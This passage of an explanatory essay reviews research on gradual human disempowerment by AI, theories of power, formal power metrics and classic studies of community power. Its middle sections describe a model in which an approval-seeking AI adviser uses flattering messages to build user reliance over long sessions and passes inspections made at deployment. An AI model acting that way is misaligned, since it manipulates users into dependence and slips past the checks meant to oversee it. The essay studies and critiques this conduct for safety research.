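# Measuring gradual human disempowerment when no one is overtly coerced

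## What is gradual disempowerment, and why is it hard to see?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, with no seizure of power. The idea comes from research on the risks of advanced AI, which had mostly dealt with people misusing AI systems or with AI systems abruptly escaping control. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could also lose influence slowly. The same six researchers repeated the argument in *Position* (2025), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that defends a view instead of reporting experiments. By October 2026 the idea had reached general readers through articles such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

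The claim is a forecast based on a chain of reasoning, some economic statistics and historical analogies, not on measurements of the loss itself.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they think today's economies and governments are fairly well aligned. They see two causes. The explicit one is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The implicit one is that institutions cannot run without people. A firm needs workers, whose wages also make them customers. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and it needs most of them to comply without force. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit cause matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

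AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. A system that can do most cognitive work leaves less for them to move on to. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps a person in every decision loses business to a rival that does not, and governments feel similar pressure from other governments. The effects can also start before the automation does, since a firm that plans to automate a job in five years has little reason to train anyone for it now.

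In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, less production will follow what wage-earners buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two possible outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay comfortable and perhaps grow richer, but have less and less influence over what happens. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to secure food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect because growth and living standards would both look healthy.

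Culture has depended on people more loosely. Beliefs and practices needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a doctrine that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This still allowed a great deal of harm, but it set a limit. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a belief could spread widely without benefiting any of the people who hold it.

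*Gradual Disempowerment* compares states funded by AI companies to "rentier states", governments that live on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to answer less to the public, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, a check that automated forces would weaken. The comparison with rentier states is important because it is the nearest thing to evidence that institutions which need people less will serve them less, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim. But it is only an analogy. A country with long-established courts and competitive elections might keep serving its citizens long after it stopped needing their taxes, and we can't tell from the oil states how long that would last.

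Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to repair a failing one only moves the burden. The state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, for instance, but people who live on a public payment would have less influence over the government than taxpayers had, and the government would have more power over them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another until, in practice, nobody could reverse them.

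### Doubts about the forecast

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, describes the issue as potentially very important but its likelihood as very uncertain, while others are more sceptical.

The fullest critique is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes. Davidson accepts that human wages may vanish, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses out even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit replied in the discussion under the post that property rights last only as long as a state enforces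 them, and that owners can lose control of what they still own in name. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue as "His Majesty's", but the king has almost no say in it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded.

Most people lose influence on either account, so this dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem. But it does affect what to count, because a figure for the influence of "humans" as a whole could hold steady while nearly every individual's share fell.

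In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who notice, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so these cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Still, if open conflict accompanies the spread of AI, part of the process will be easy to see.

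Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, which is a reason to put off working on it. This holds only if somebody can tell that the problem has begun. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but think they may eventually decide little. Researchers can already investigate whether votes still change anything, without waiting to learn whose forecast was right.

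### Three dimensions of power

Political scientists faced a related difficulty in the 1950s and 1960s, when they tried to find out who ran American towns where nobody seemed to be giving orders. The debate that followed produced three accounts of power. A town deciding whether to admit a factory can illustrate all three.

The *first dimension of power* is winning an open conflict over a decision. For example, a company wants a site by the river, a residents' group opposes it, and the council votes six to three for the company. Anyone can read in the minutes who wanted what and who won. If the council had relied on an AI system's assessment of the site, the minutes would still record the objections and the vote.

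The *second dimension of power*, or agenda control, is keeping issues or options from coming up for decision. Residents worry about smoke, but it never appears on the council's agenda. Perhaps the rules require a technical study that no resident can afford, or councillors keep quiet because they expect the company to leave. Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which drew attention to this dimension, observed that people can dominate a town without being conscious of it, because no one has seriously challenged them. Software that sorts residents' letters could have the same effect without anyone intending it, if it filed the complaints about smoke under "general correspondence".

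The *third dimension of power* is shaping what people believe and want, so that no conflict arises. This time the residents do not mind the smoke. They may have weighed it against the jobs and accepted it. Or they may have learned everything they know about the factory from the company's publicity, or from an AI assistant that emphasized jobs and left out asthma. An observer in the council chamber would see contented residents in either case.

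### Why the usual signs would be missing

People who monitor political freedom look for threats, bans, protests and rigged votes. Most of these occur when force meets resistance, but gradual disempowerment needs little force. Employers don't need to threaten workers whose strike would stop nothing, and there is no need to rig an election if the winner will follow the same automated advice as the loser would have. Protests may be absent too, because people protest only when they notice a loss, can name someone responsible and think that complaining might help.

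Suppose the factory came, and ten years have passed. The council still meets and elections are honest. Planning applications that took eight months now take a week because an AI system assesses them, and the factory's taxes have paid for a school. The council had a sensible reason each time it delegated a bit more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how delegations that are reasonable one at a time can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, leaving formal authority in place but with little influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say the danger is that "no single change appears catastrophic".

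Now the council holds a public hearing on extending the factory, and nobody turns up. The residents may be content, they may have given up after the council ignored them twice, or some may not know that the extension was ever open to question. Attendance is zero in every case, so it can't show whether the residents consent or are powerless. If researchers count every quiet town as dominated, as those who already believe in hidden power may be tempted to do, no observation could ever show that one was free.

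### Delegation and loss of influence

People *delegate* when they hand over a task but can still check the results, change the terms and take the task back. They *lose influence* when a change in what they want no longer changes what the institution does. The two can look identical at the handover, and delegation can turn into loss of influence years later without anyone deciding it should, for example when the last planner who knew how to assess a site retires. This is why it matters whether people could regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to retain the necessary expertise.

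Delegation can also be the right choice. Davidson even says that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human decision-makers are so flawed. 80,000 Hours likewise separates a future that people would endorse from an unintentional handover that few would want. Counting every transfer of work to a machine as a loss would mean assuming, before collecting any evidence, that delegation is always harmful.

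It would also confuse disempowerment with the wide use of AI. A short LessWrong forum post, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. A commenter gives the example of the piano, a machine that lets a composer do far more than the human voice allows. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, argues that deferring to AI is also not a sure sign of disempowerment, nor a problem in itself.

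Loss of skill is more closely related to gradual disempowerment. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organisation keeps its output steady while running down the training, review and experience that reliable work depends on. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a causal chain in which delegation erodes human capacity, and people without that capacity can no longer contest decisions. But skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. A town with no engineers of its own keeps its influence if it can dismiss its consultant and hire another, while residents who are engineers have none if the council never has to listen to them.

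In a coup, with or without AI, some group intends to take control and others have reason to stop it, so there are plans to uncover and orders to trace. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, needs no such group, only firms, officials and individuals who each follow their own incentives. An investigator who searched only for conspirators would therefore miss it, even though the result may be much the same. Davidson regards the slow route as a distinct way of reaching extreme concentration of power.

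Any proposed measure must therefore be able to distinguish people who have lost influence from people who have delegated gladly. A reading that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence for either. Suppose the council accepts 97 per cent of the AI system's planning recommendations. Councillors might do this because they study each one and find the system reliable, or because they stopped reading them years ago. The share of council papers drafted by AI has the same problem. AI's share of GDP, one of the society-wide indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, also has it when used alone.

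Suppose instead that the residents turn against night shifts at the factory and elect councillors who promise to end them. The permits should change if the town has only delegated the decisions, because the new council can instruct the system differently, but they will continue as before if the town has lost influence. Such a case can help distinguish the two towns, but one alone would not settle the matter, since a council may have a good reason to disappoint its voters, such as a contract it cannot break.

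## What exactly is lost if nobody takes power away?

The word "disempowerment" suggests that one party does something to another. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such party, and some well-known definitions of power would then imply that nothing had happened. Anyone who wants to measure the loss therefore has to decide first what it consists of, and political theorists disagree about that.

### Does power need a power-holder?

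Bachrach and Baratz, the political scientists who had drawn attention to agenda control, also gave one of the strictest definitions of power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they held that A has power over B only if the two want different things, B gives way, and B does so for fear of losing something B values more than what B gives up. They imagine a sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The sentry exercises power if the man stops because he is afraid of being shot, but not if he stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries.

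The council that accepts 97 per cent of an AI system's planning recommendations is not threatened either, so on this definition the system has no power over it. Bachrach and Baratz called compliance without threats "authority" when B complies for reasons that B accepts, and "influence" when B complies without fear or reasons. This distinction is more useful here than their definition of power, because it separates councillors who have grounds for trusting the system from councillors who have stopped thinking about it. A researcher could test whether councillors can defend recommendations they have accepted.

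Bachrach and Baratz also warned that agreement can be mistaken for power. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will get them all enacted without having much power over Congress. An AI system trained on a council's past decisions might likewise have a high acceptance rate without much power over the councillors, because it follows them.

Steven Lukes, the sociologist who added the third dimension of power, argues that power requires no threat or open conflict. People can hold power without using it, and it can have effects they didn't intend, but in his view somebody has to hold it. In a 2025 preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*, which the magazine Circus Bazaar published, Lukes attributes power to individuals and groups, not to impersonal structures, machines or algorithms. He declines to predict how AI will affect power, beyond remarking that AI favours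 people who know how to use it. He endorses the argument that large AI models, like libraries and markets, are a social technology for organising what humans have produced, and adds that the models lack independent moral judgment.

That description fits earlier chatbots better than today's AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps. But Lukes also attributes power only to people because he wants to hold the powerful responsible. If an algorithm has the power, its owners can blame the algorithm. Bahrami (2025) takes a middle position, in which AI is not an agent but has an "agential quality", and the dominance it supports need not even benefit the elite.

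The political theorist Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes's view leaves out too much. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, she and Lukes debate the point using housing in older American cities, where poor and black residents struggled to find decent homes. Both agree that a landlord who turns away black tenants has power over them. They disagree about the families who moved to the suburbs to protect their investments and pay lower taxes, which eroded the cities' tax base. Few of these families meant any harm, and none could have prevented it alone. Lukes calls such an outcome structural, and speaks of power only to the extent that somebody might have made a difference, such as an official who could have challenged zoning rules. Hayward still counts it as power, because people created the arrangements and could change them, and because the arrangements restrict some residents far more than others.

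Her history of mortgage lending is the part most relevant to AI. From the New Deal era, the Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans to white families who bought in racially exclusive areas, and refused most black families. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but suburban owners had property values to protect and local governments that answered only to residents, so the pattern of exclusion continued with nobody administering it. A series of AI purchases could have a similar effect. Once the officials who chose each system retired, their successors would work within limits that none of them had set.

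The dialogue takes its title from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his house. The tractor driver tells him that the orders came from the bank, that the bank gets its orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

Hayward and Lukes are closer than they first appear, because Lukes accepts that officials who did not cause a problem are powerful if they could help to remedy it. On either view, an investigator should look for people who could change the arrangement. If the investigator finds nobody, Lukes would not call it power, but the farmer would still have no house. It seems best to separate disempowerment from blame, which requires a power-holder. People are disempowered if they could once affect what happened to them and no longer can, whether or not anyone is to blame.

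### Ways to lose without a wrongdoer

Several theories of power start from the person who has or lacks it. The simplest treats power as ability, or "power to". *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* says that people have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

The ability to get what you want is easy to confuse with the good fortune of getting it anyway. *Power and luck* (2012) sets out the philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between "luck", the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness", the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose that a council does what its residents want 90 per cent of the time when they stay at home and 92 per cent of the time when they campaign. In the next town the figures are 40 and 75 per cent. Campaigning adds only two percentage points in the first town but 35 in the second.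 A satisfaction survey would rank the first town higher, even though its residents have less power. In relative disempowerment, the comfortable kind, people have high luck but their decisiveness is falling.

This measure can also mislead. Campaigning may add little because the council already serves its residents well for fear of being voted out. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, defends the idea that people can hold power without intervening, against Barry's objection that this mistakes luck for power. One way to check would be to compare councillors seeking re-election with those about to retire. If the retiring ones serve residents just as well, fear of the voters probably isn't the explanation.

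Philip Pettit and other "neorepublican" philosophers instead define freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so is a town whose AI supplier has always served it well but could alter the system overnight without asking. Good results are therefore no evidence against domination. A researcher would need to look at protections, such as whether the town can inspect an update, refuse it, or change supplier, and whether it has ever done so. But everyone depends on somebody's goodwill to some degree, and Lukes notes in his preface that philosophers still disagree about which power counts as arbitrary. The measure therefore needs a stated standard of adequate control, or it will classify everyone as dominated.

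Domination still implies a dominator, in this case the supplier, although Haugaard and Pettit agree in *A conversation on power and republicanism* that many inequalities are unintended effects of social action, and that these also matter. Hayward's *De-Facing Power* goes further and describes power as a network of laws, norms, identities and institutions that limit what anyone can do, including those who seem to be in charge. Everyone lives within such boundaries, so finding them is little evidence of disempowerment. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, judges boundaries by how much the people affected can help reshape them. For the planning system, that would mean recording who may propose a change to its criteria, how many proposals residents make, and how many succeed.

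Hayward's standard is close to *collective agency*, the ability of a group of people to change what their institutions do through actions such as voting, buying, objecting or withholding work. This is what people would lose if the forecast of gradual disempowerment came true, so it is the best candidate to measure.

### Is there a fourth, "pre-emptive" face of power?

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose that AI adds a fourth face of power to the three that political scientists already recognise. They call it pre-emptive power, which means anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance. A hospital system that predicts which patients will deteriorate can move them up the list before any doctor has considered them. Similar systems order an investigator's queue of cases or reposition a trader's portfolio. By the time someone takes a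 visible decision, the software has removed many of the possibilities. Tumin and Edelmann therefore think it is no longer enough to ask who decided, and would also ask who set the system's objectives, chose its data, fixed the thresholds for action, designed the means of overriding it and answers for mistakes.

Much of this looks like agenda control carried out faster. A queue that puts some cases last keeps them from coming up for decision, and the second dimension of power already covers that. Tumin and Edelmann reply, in effect, that the older accounts assumed human institutions working at human speed. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. Their paper is a conceptual proposal. A later version, *AI Power at Tempo*, applies the framework to eight cases in fields such as policing, social work and healthcare.

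Pre-emption creates a distinct measurement problem, because acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check whether the forecast was right. If a bank refuses loans to everyone its software predicts will default, it never learns how many would have repaid. To find out, researchers would need the institution to make forecasts without acting on them in some randomly chosen cases. That may be unacceptable where lives are at stake, and then part of the effect will remain unknown.

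### A model of an adviser that can only talk

None of these theories quantifies what is lost. Oberman (2026) does so in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* for the very small case of one person and one AI that can give advice but cannot act. Such a system seems safe because the person can always ignore it. Oberman asks whether it stays safe if the person gradually stops ignoring it.

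Let ε (epsilon) be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, the person does as the adviser recommends in one round out of five on average, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the latest message builds reliance. Flattering or habit-forming messages have a high η. The factor (1 − ε) is the room left for growth, and δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades. With ε at 0.2, η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the next value of ε is 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. If the adviser keeps sending messages with the same η, ε settles at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds in this example.

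Oberman illustrates this with driving directions. A driver asks an assistant for directions, finds they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places, and has only lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The person's power, in this model, is the value that they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, let the person choose the best plan for the rounds in which they act for themselves, and then let the adviser choose the messages that would hurt that plan most. In symbols:

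W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of [ min over the adviser's messages of V ]

where x is the person's situation and V is the total value they can expect, with later rounds counting for less. Taking the worst case does not mean that Oberman expects advisers to be malicious. It follows from Pettit's idea that what matters is what the other party *could* do.

The adviser's power is its ability to move events away from the course they would take if the person acted alone. Oberman measures this as the largest difference in any event's probability with and without the adviser. In a single round, this difference is at most ε. An adviser has no power if nobody follows it, but if somebody always follows it, it has as much power as if it acted directly. This is power only in what Lukes's preface calls its thinnest sense, the capacity to produce effects, so the adviser can have it without moral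 responsibility.

Oberman proves that as ε rises, the value a person can guarantee falls or stays the same, whatever that person wants. The proof requires that the adviser could recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Without this condition, the adviser may gain nothing from obedience. For example, if it can only recommend B but wants the person to do A, a more obedient person is less likely to do A.

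### Three parts of the loss

The model's index of disempowerment compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what they can expect now. It breaks down as follows:

loss = displacement + channel loss − benevolence

*Displacement* is the damage already done to the person's situation. If our driver sold the car on the assistant's advice and can't afford another, the driver is worse off even after deleting the assistant. *Channel loss* is the gap between what the person could achieve alone from their current situation and what they can guarantee while relying on the assistant as much as they do now. *Benevolence* is a credit for how much better the actual adviser treats them than the worst possible one would.

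Suppose that in each round a person can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy one worth 0, and that alone they would always choose the hard one. At ε = 0.4, the channel loss is 0.4 per round. The total loss is also 0.4 if the adviser always recommends the easy task, because benevolence is then zero. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, benevolence is 0.4 and the total loss is zero. Oberman comments that the person has still lost control in this second case, because they could not resist if the adviser stopped being benevolent.

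So the total and the channel loss can lead to different conclusions about the same contented user. Someone who cares only about outcomes will look at the total, while someone who accepts Pettit's view of freedom will look at the channel loss. A study that reported only one would implicitly take a side in this philosophical dispute.

Neither figure fully separates loss of influence from willing delegation. People who delegate can take the task back, but in the model the person never chooses how much to rely on the adviser, because ε rises with the adviser's messages and falls over time. A user who could stop tomorrow therefore has the same ε as one who couldn't, so a researcher would have to test the ability to stop separately.

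### Why sixteen rounds differ from fifteen

Why would an adviser build reliance at all? Oberman supposes that it seeks approval from the user and values future approval as well as present approval. In the paper's numerical example:

- a reliance-building message earns 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer (c = 0.1)
- it closes one hundredth of the remaining gap to total reliance (η = 0.01)
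- approval in each round rises one for one with reliance (α = 1), because users who defer second-guess less
- approval one round later is worth 95 per cent as much (γ = 0.95)
- reliance does not fade during the relationship (δ = 0).

Suppose a session starts with no reliance and ends with a complete reset of the system's memory and the user's reliance. One reliance-building message in the opening round lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1, then raises it by 0.01 in every later round. In a 15-round session, the discounted gains from the 14 later rounds add up to 0.097, so the adviser does better without the message. A 16th round brings the total to 0.102, which makes sending the message the better policy even though the adviser's abilities and goals are the same.

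The effect at 16 rounds is tiny, since the adviser gains from sending only one such message, which raises reliance (ε) from zero to 0.01. Reliance grows much further if the relationship is never reset. The first message then adds 0.19 to future approval, and each later one adds 0.19 × (1 − ε), because there is less room for reliance to grow. The adviser gains by continuing until this falls below the 0.1 it loses by sending the message, which happens when ε reaches about 0.47, after 64 rounds. It then gives only its most helpful answers, and reliance stays at that level. The user can now guarantee about 53 per cent of what they could have had alone. With a more patient adviser (γ = 0.99), the same formula shows reliance levelling off at about 0.90.

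An inspector who examines the system on the day it goes into service will pass it, because reliance is zero and no message can yet change behaviour. Requiring that no single message shift behaviour by more than the current ε adds nothing, because ε is defined as the most a message can shift it, so the test can never fail. Reading the messages for bad advice may not help either, because a message can tell users to do exactly what they had planned and still build reliance through flattery.

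Oberman proves more generally that no limit based only on reliance at the start, regardless of how far ahead the adviser plans, can rule out a nearly total loss. An inspector would have to measure reliance again later or restrict the relationship itself.

Two such restrictions help. A cap on ε limits the channel loss if something outside the conversation enforces it, and resetting reliance often enough removes the incentive to build it. But neither undoes displacement. Suppose a user follows advice one time in twenty, and the adviser always recommends the same irreversible mistake. After 50 rounds, the chance that the user has made it is 92 per cent. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards memory that users may value.

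How much of this applies to real products depends on whether they behave as if they were planning for future approval. Training that rewarded only the rating of each single reply would give an assistant no incentive to build reliance. The numerical example also assumes that the most helpful answers build no reliance, but the driver in Oberman's own illustration stops checking because the directions are good. That kind of reliance could be sensible, and it could grow without anyone scheming. The numerical example shows that a harmful incentive can appear when a relationship gets longer, but it doesn't estimate how much reliance any existing assistant has produced.

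### Other formal measures

AI researchers had already proposed several ways to quantify power. The most cautious only ranks people, counting one person as at least as powerful as another if the first could bring about every future the second could. Few would dispute such a ranking, but it often can't order two people. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one, each of whom can do things the other can't. Getting a single number requires a further assumption, which differs from measure to measure.

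Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced POWER in 2021 to study whether AI systems would seek power. It is an average of how well an agent could do on each of many possible goals. Oberman objects that the result depends on how likely the researcher takes each goal to be, and that the measure doesn't separate control from luck. If an AI system met all of somebody's needs whatever that person did, the person would score high on POWER while controlling nothing. Anyone using POWER to look for relative disempowerment would miss such cases, which are the ones they need to find.

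In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the amount of information, in bits, that its actions can carry into the future state of the world. Someone who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and someone whose actions make no difference has none. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores how much people care about the outcomes, so a choice among eight careers counts the same as a choice among eight ringtones.

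Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead. They estimate the probability that a person would achieve each possible goal, given what that person knows, how well they reason and how others behave. They then raise each probability to a power greater than one, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. With squared probabilities, somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Somebody who can only choose between two fair coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can reach any of four outcomes with probability one half. The squares add up to one, which gives zero bits. Because the probabilities depend on what people know, a right that they don't understand how to use rightly adds little to their measured power.

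The measure is also useful when people's wants may have been influenced. It covers goals that a person *might* have, so if residents lose the ability to stop a factory, their score falls even if someone has persuaded them not to mind. But it counts all goals equally, so eight new ringtones could outweigh the loss of a vote, depending on which goals the researcher lists.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) combines individual scores across a population so that the people with the least power count most. If two residents have two bits each, the combined score in the simplest version of the formula is 1. If one has four bits and the other none, the total is still four bits, but the score drops to about −0.09. The score therefore reflects the concentration of power that Davidson expects, which a simple total would miss.

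Heitzig and Potham designed these scores as goals for AI systems, whereas Oberman studies how an adviser with a different goal gradually reduces human power. Using either of their scores to monitor a real town would require a model of how the town works, a list of possible goals and a model of how residents behave. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation to a companion paper.

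### What the model of advice leaves out

Oberman's model concerns one person and one adviser, and individual losses do not simply add up to a collective one. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the factory, and without advice they would reject it by 520 to 480. Each has an ε of only 0.1, but they all use the same assistant, which favours the factory. About 100 votes then follow the advice and the other 900 split as before, so the factory wins by about 532 to 468. The majority has lost the decision even though each voter lost only a tenth of their control over their own vote. Oberman also points out that the people who would enforce a cap on reliance may be users themselves, so the cap might not stay independent across a whole society.

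The model holds the default course fixed, but people lose skills they don't practise. A driver who switches off the assistant after ten years without planning a route will plan routes less well than before, so resetting reliance would not restore the skill. The true loss could therefore exceed the model's figure even if the adviser was not trying to build reliance.

The index also measures everything against what the person wanted at the start, and Oberman leaves changes in wants to future work. This excludes the third dimension of power. The model can't represent an adviser manipulating people into wanting something else, or people sensibly changing their minds after learning something.

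Finally, people in the model either obey the advice or ignore it. Real users often do something in between. A driver who sees an odd detour, for example, may guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman notes that the model's upper limits overstate the loss for someone who can use advice this way.

### Which quantities could researchers estimate?

Reliance is the most promising, but the acceptance rate is a poor guide to it. If people follow the advice with probability ε and otherwise choose for themselves, they will still agree with it some of the time. Writing p for how often their own choice would have matched:

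acceptance rate = ε + (1 − ε) × p

The council's 97 per cent acceptance rate is compatible with almost any degree of reliance on the system. If councillors working alone would have reached the same answer as the system in 97 per cent of cases, ε is zero. If they would have done so in 90 per cent of cases, ε is 0.7, and if in half, ε is 0.94. Researchers therefore need to know what councillors decide without the system.

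Even then, a councillor who studies each recommendation and finds it convincing will look reliant as long as the advice is good. The outcomes a person can guarantee depend on how they respond to bad advice, so a trial has to include at least some wrong advice.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (ε) | Vary the advice at random, sometimes making it wrong, and see how many decisions change | Reliance may differ between routine and important decisions |
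| Growth and fading of reliance (η, δ) | Repeat the estimate over months of use, and again after a break | People also learn when advice deserves trust |
| Approval that comes from reliance (α) | Compare how heavy and light users rate identical answers | Heavy users may have liked the product from the start |
| Default course | Record decisions before adoption, then keep some cases free of AI | Skills and circumstances change |
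| How far ahead the adviser plans (γ) | Examine its memory, session length and training objective | Companies hold most of this information |
| Guaranteed value (W) | Expose volunteers to bad advice and see what they still achieve | No trial can include every possible message |

Conversation records give a rougher indication. *Who's in Charge?* grades users' reliance in steps. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. At the "moderate" level, the user uses it for many problems and has difficulty functioning when it is unavailable. These grades could show whether heavy reliance is becoming more common, but they are ordered categories and can't be converted into a value of ε. They also depend on what users mention, and a user who has stopped checking may not say so.

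## How did studies of local politics look for power in decisions?

Researchers disagreed about how to find out who ran American towns. Some asked well-informed people to name the powerful. Others reconstructed particular decisions and noted whose proposals won. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions, and each thought the other had reached its conclusion because of the method it used.

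### Asking who has power: Atlanta

Floyd Hunter was a social worker in Atlanta until 1948, when his employers fired him for letting a presidential candidate use the agency's building for a speech against segregation. He then trained as a sociologist and returned to study where the city's policies came from, since they seemed to appear suddenly and few residents knew who was behind them. His 1953 book *Community Power Structure* launched the *reputational method* of studying power, in which researchers ask informed people who has it.

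Domhoff, in *Atlanta*, a defence of Hunter by a fellow sociologist, describes the procedure:

1. Hunter collected lists of leaders in business, government, civic life and "society" from sources such as the Chamber of Commerce and the League of Women Voters. The lists held 175 names.
2. A panel of 14 professionals who knew the city well picked the top leaders from the lists, and Hunter kept the 40 people with the most votes.
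3. He interviewed 27 of the 40, asking who mattered most, how well they knew one another and what the city's two main issues were.

The interviewees could suggest people not on the list, and Hunter added five who received at least four nominations. He also asked 34 leaders of the black community and 14 planners and welfare workers most of the same questions.

Most interviewees believed that a few men ran Atlanta, chiefly the owners, executives and lawyers of its largest businesses. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, joined the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. Hunter described them as overlapping "crowds" rather than a single hierarchy, with the bankers leading on one issue and the utility executives on another.

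A new policy usually began with friends talking at lunch or in a club. They tried the idea on other crowds, took it to a private discussion group, and perhaps planted a story in the newspaper. The public heard a formal proposal only once the leaders had agreed on it. If the leaders expected resistance, they often dropped the idea before proposing it formally.

The groups differed sharply on what the main issues were. Of 26 top leaders, 23 named a downtown business association's plan for growth. The planners and welfare workers mentioned housing and slums as often as that plan, and black leaders named schools and housing. If Hunter had interviewed only the people at the top, he would have learned who they thought was powerful but not what everyone else wanted from them.

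### Reconstructing decisions: New Haven

In a 1958 article quoted in Who Rules America?'s *power structure research*, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl called it "remarkable and indeed astounding" that Hunter had not seriously tried to test his theory on a range of specific cases. Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) did this for New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. It used the *decision method*, tracing who proposed, blocked and won particular decisions.

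Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* explains why Dahl chose the three areas he did. Party nominations determined who would hold office. Public schools took between a quarter and a third of the city's spending. Urban renewal, the federally funded clearance and rebuilding of "slum" districts, involved a great deal of money and ought to have interested business. In education, Dahl picked out eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, on matters such as eye tests, teacher promotions and school libraries.

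He credited people with direct influence if they successfully initiated a policy or vetoed one. An official whose plan for eye tests was adopted would count, and so would anyone who blocked such a plan. Someone who attended every meeting but only agreed with others would not.

To see whether an elite was in charge, Dahl listed 238 "economic notables", such as bank directors and the heads of companies with valuable property, and 231 "social notables", from families who had attended the city's debutante balls. Only 24 people were on both lists. He then looked for the notables among those who had shaped the decisions:

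| Area | Who led | Part played by the notables |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | Party leaders | None in choosing candidates for mayor |
| Schools | The mayor and his appointees to the school board | No economic notables and only a handful of social ones |
| Urban renewal | The mayor and his aides | 27 times as many as chance would predict, but only a tenth of participants, and many sat on a committee that Dahl considered a rubber stamp |

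Different people led in different areas, and the mayor, Richard Lee, linked them. Dahl also interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in decisions, and none hinted at a secret group of businessmen. He concluded that no elite ruled New Haven any longer, though he did not think the people ruled it either. Only a few had much direct influence. Most citizens had a moderate amount of indirect influence, because politicians kept voters' wishes in mind.

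### What each side thought the other had missed

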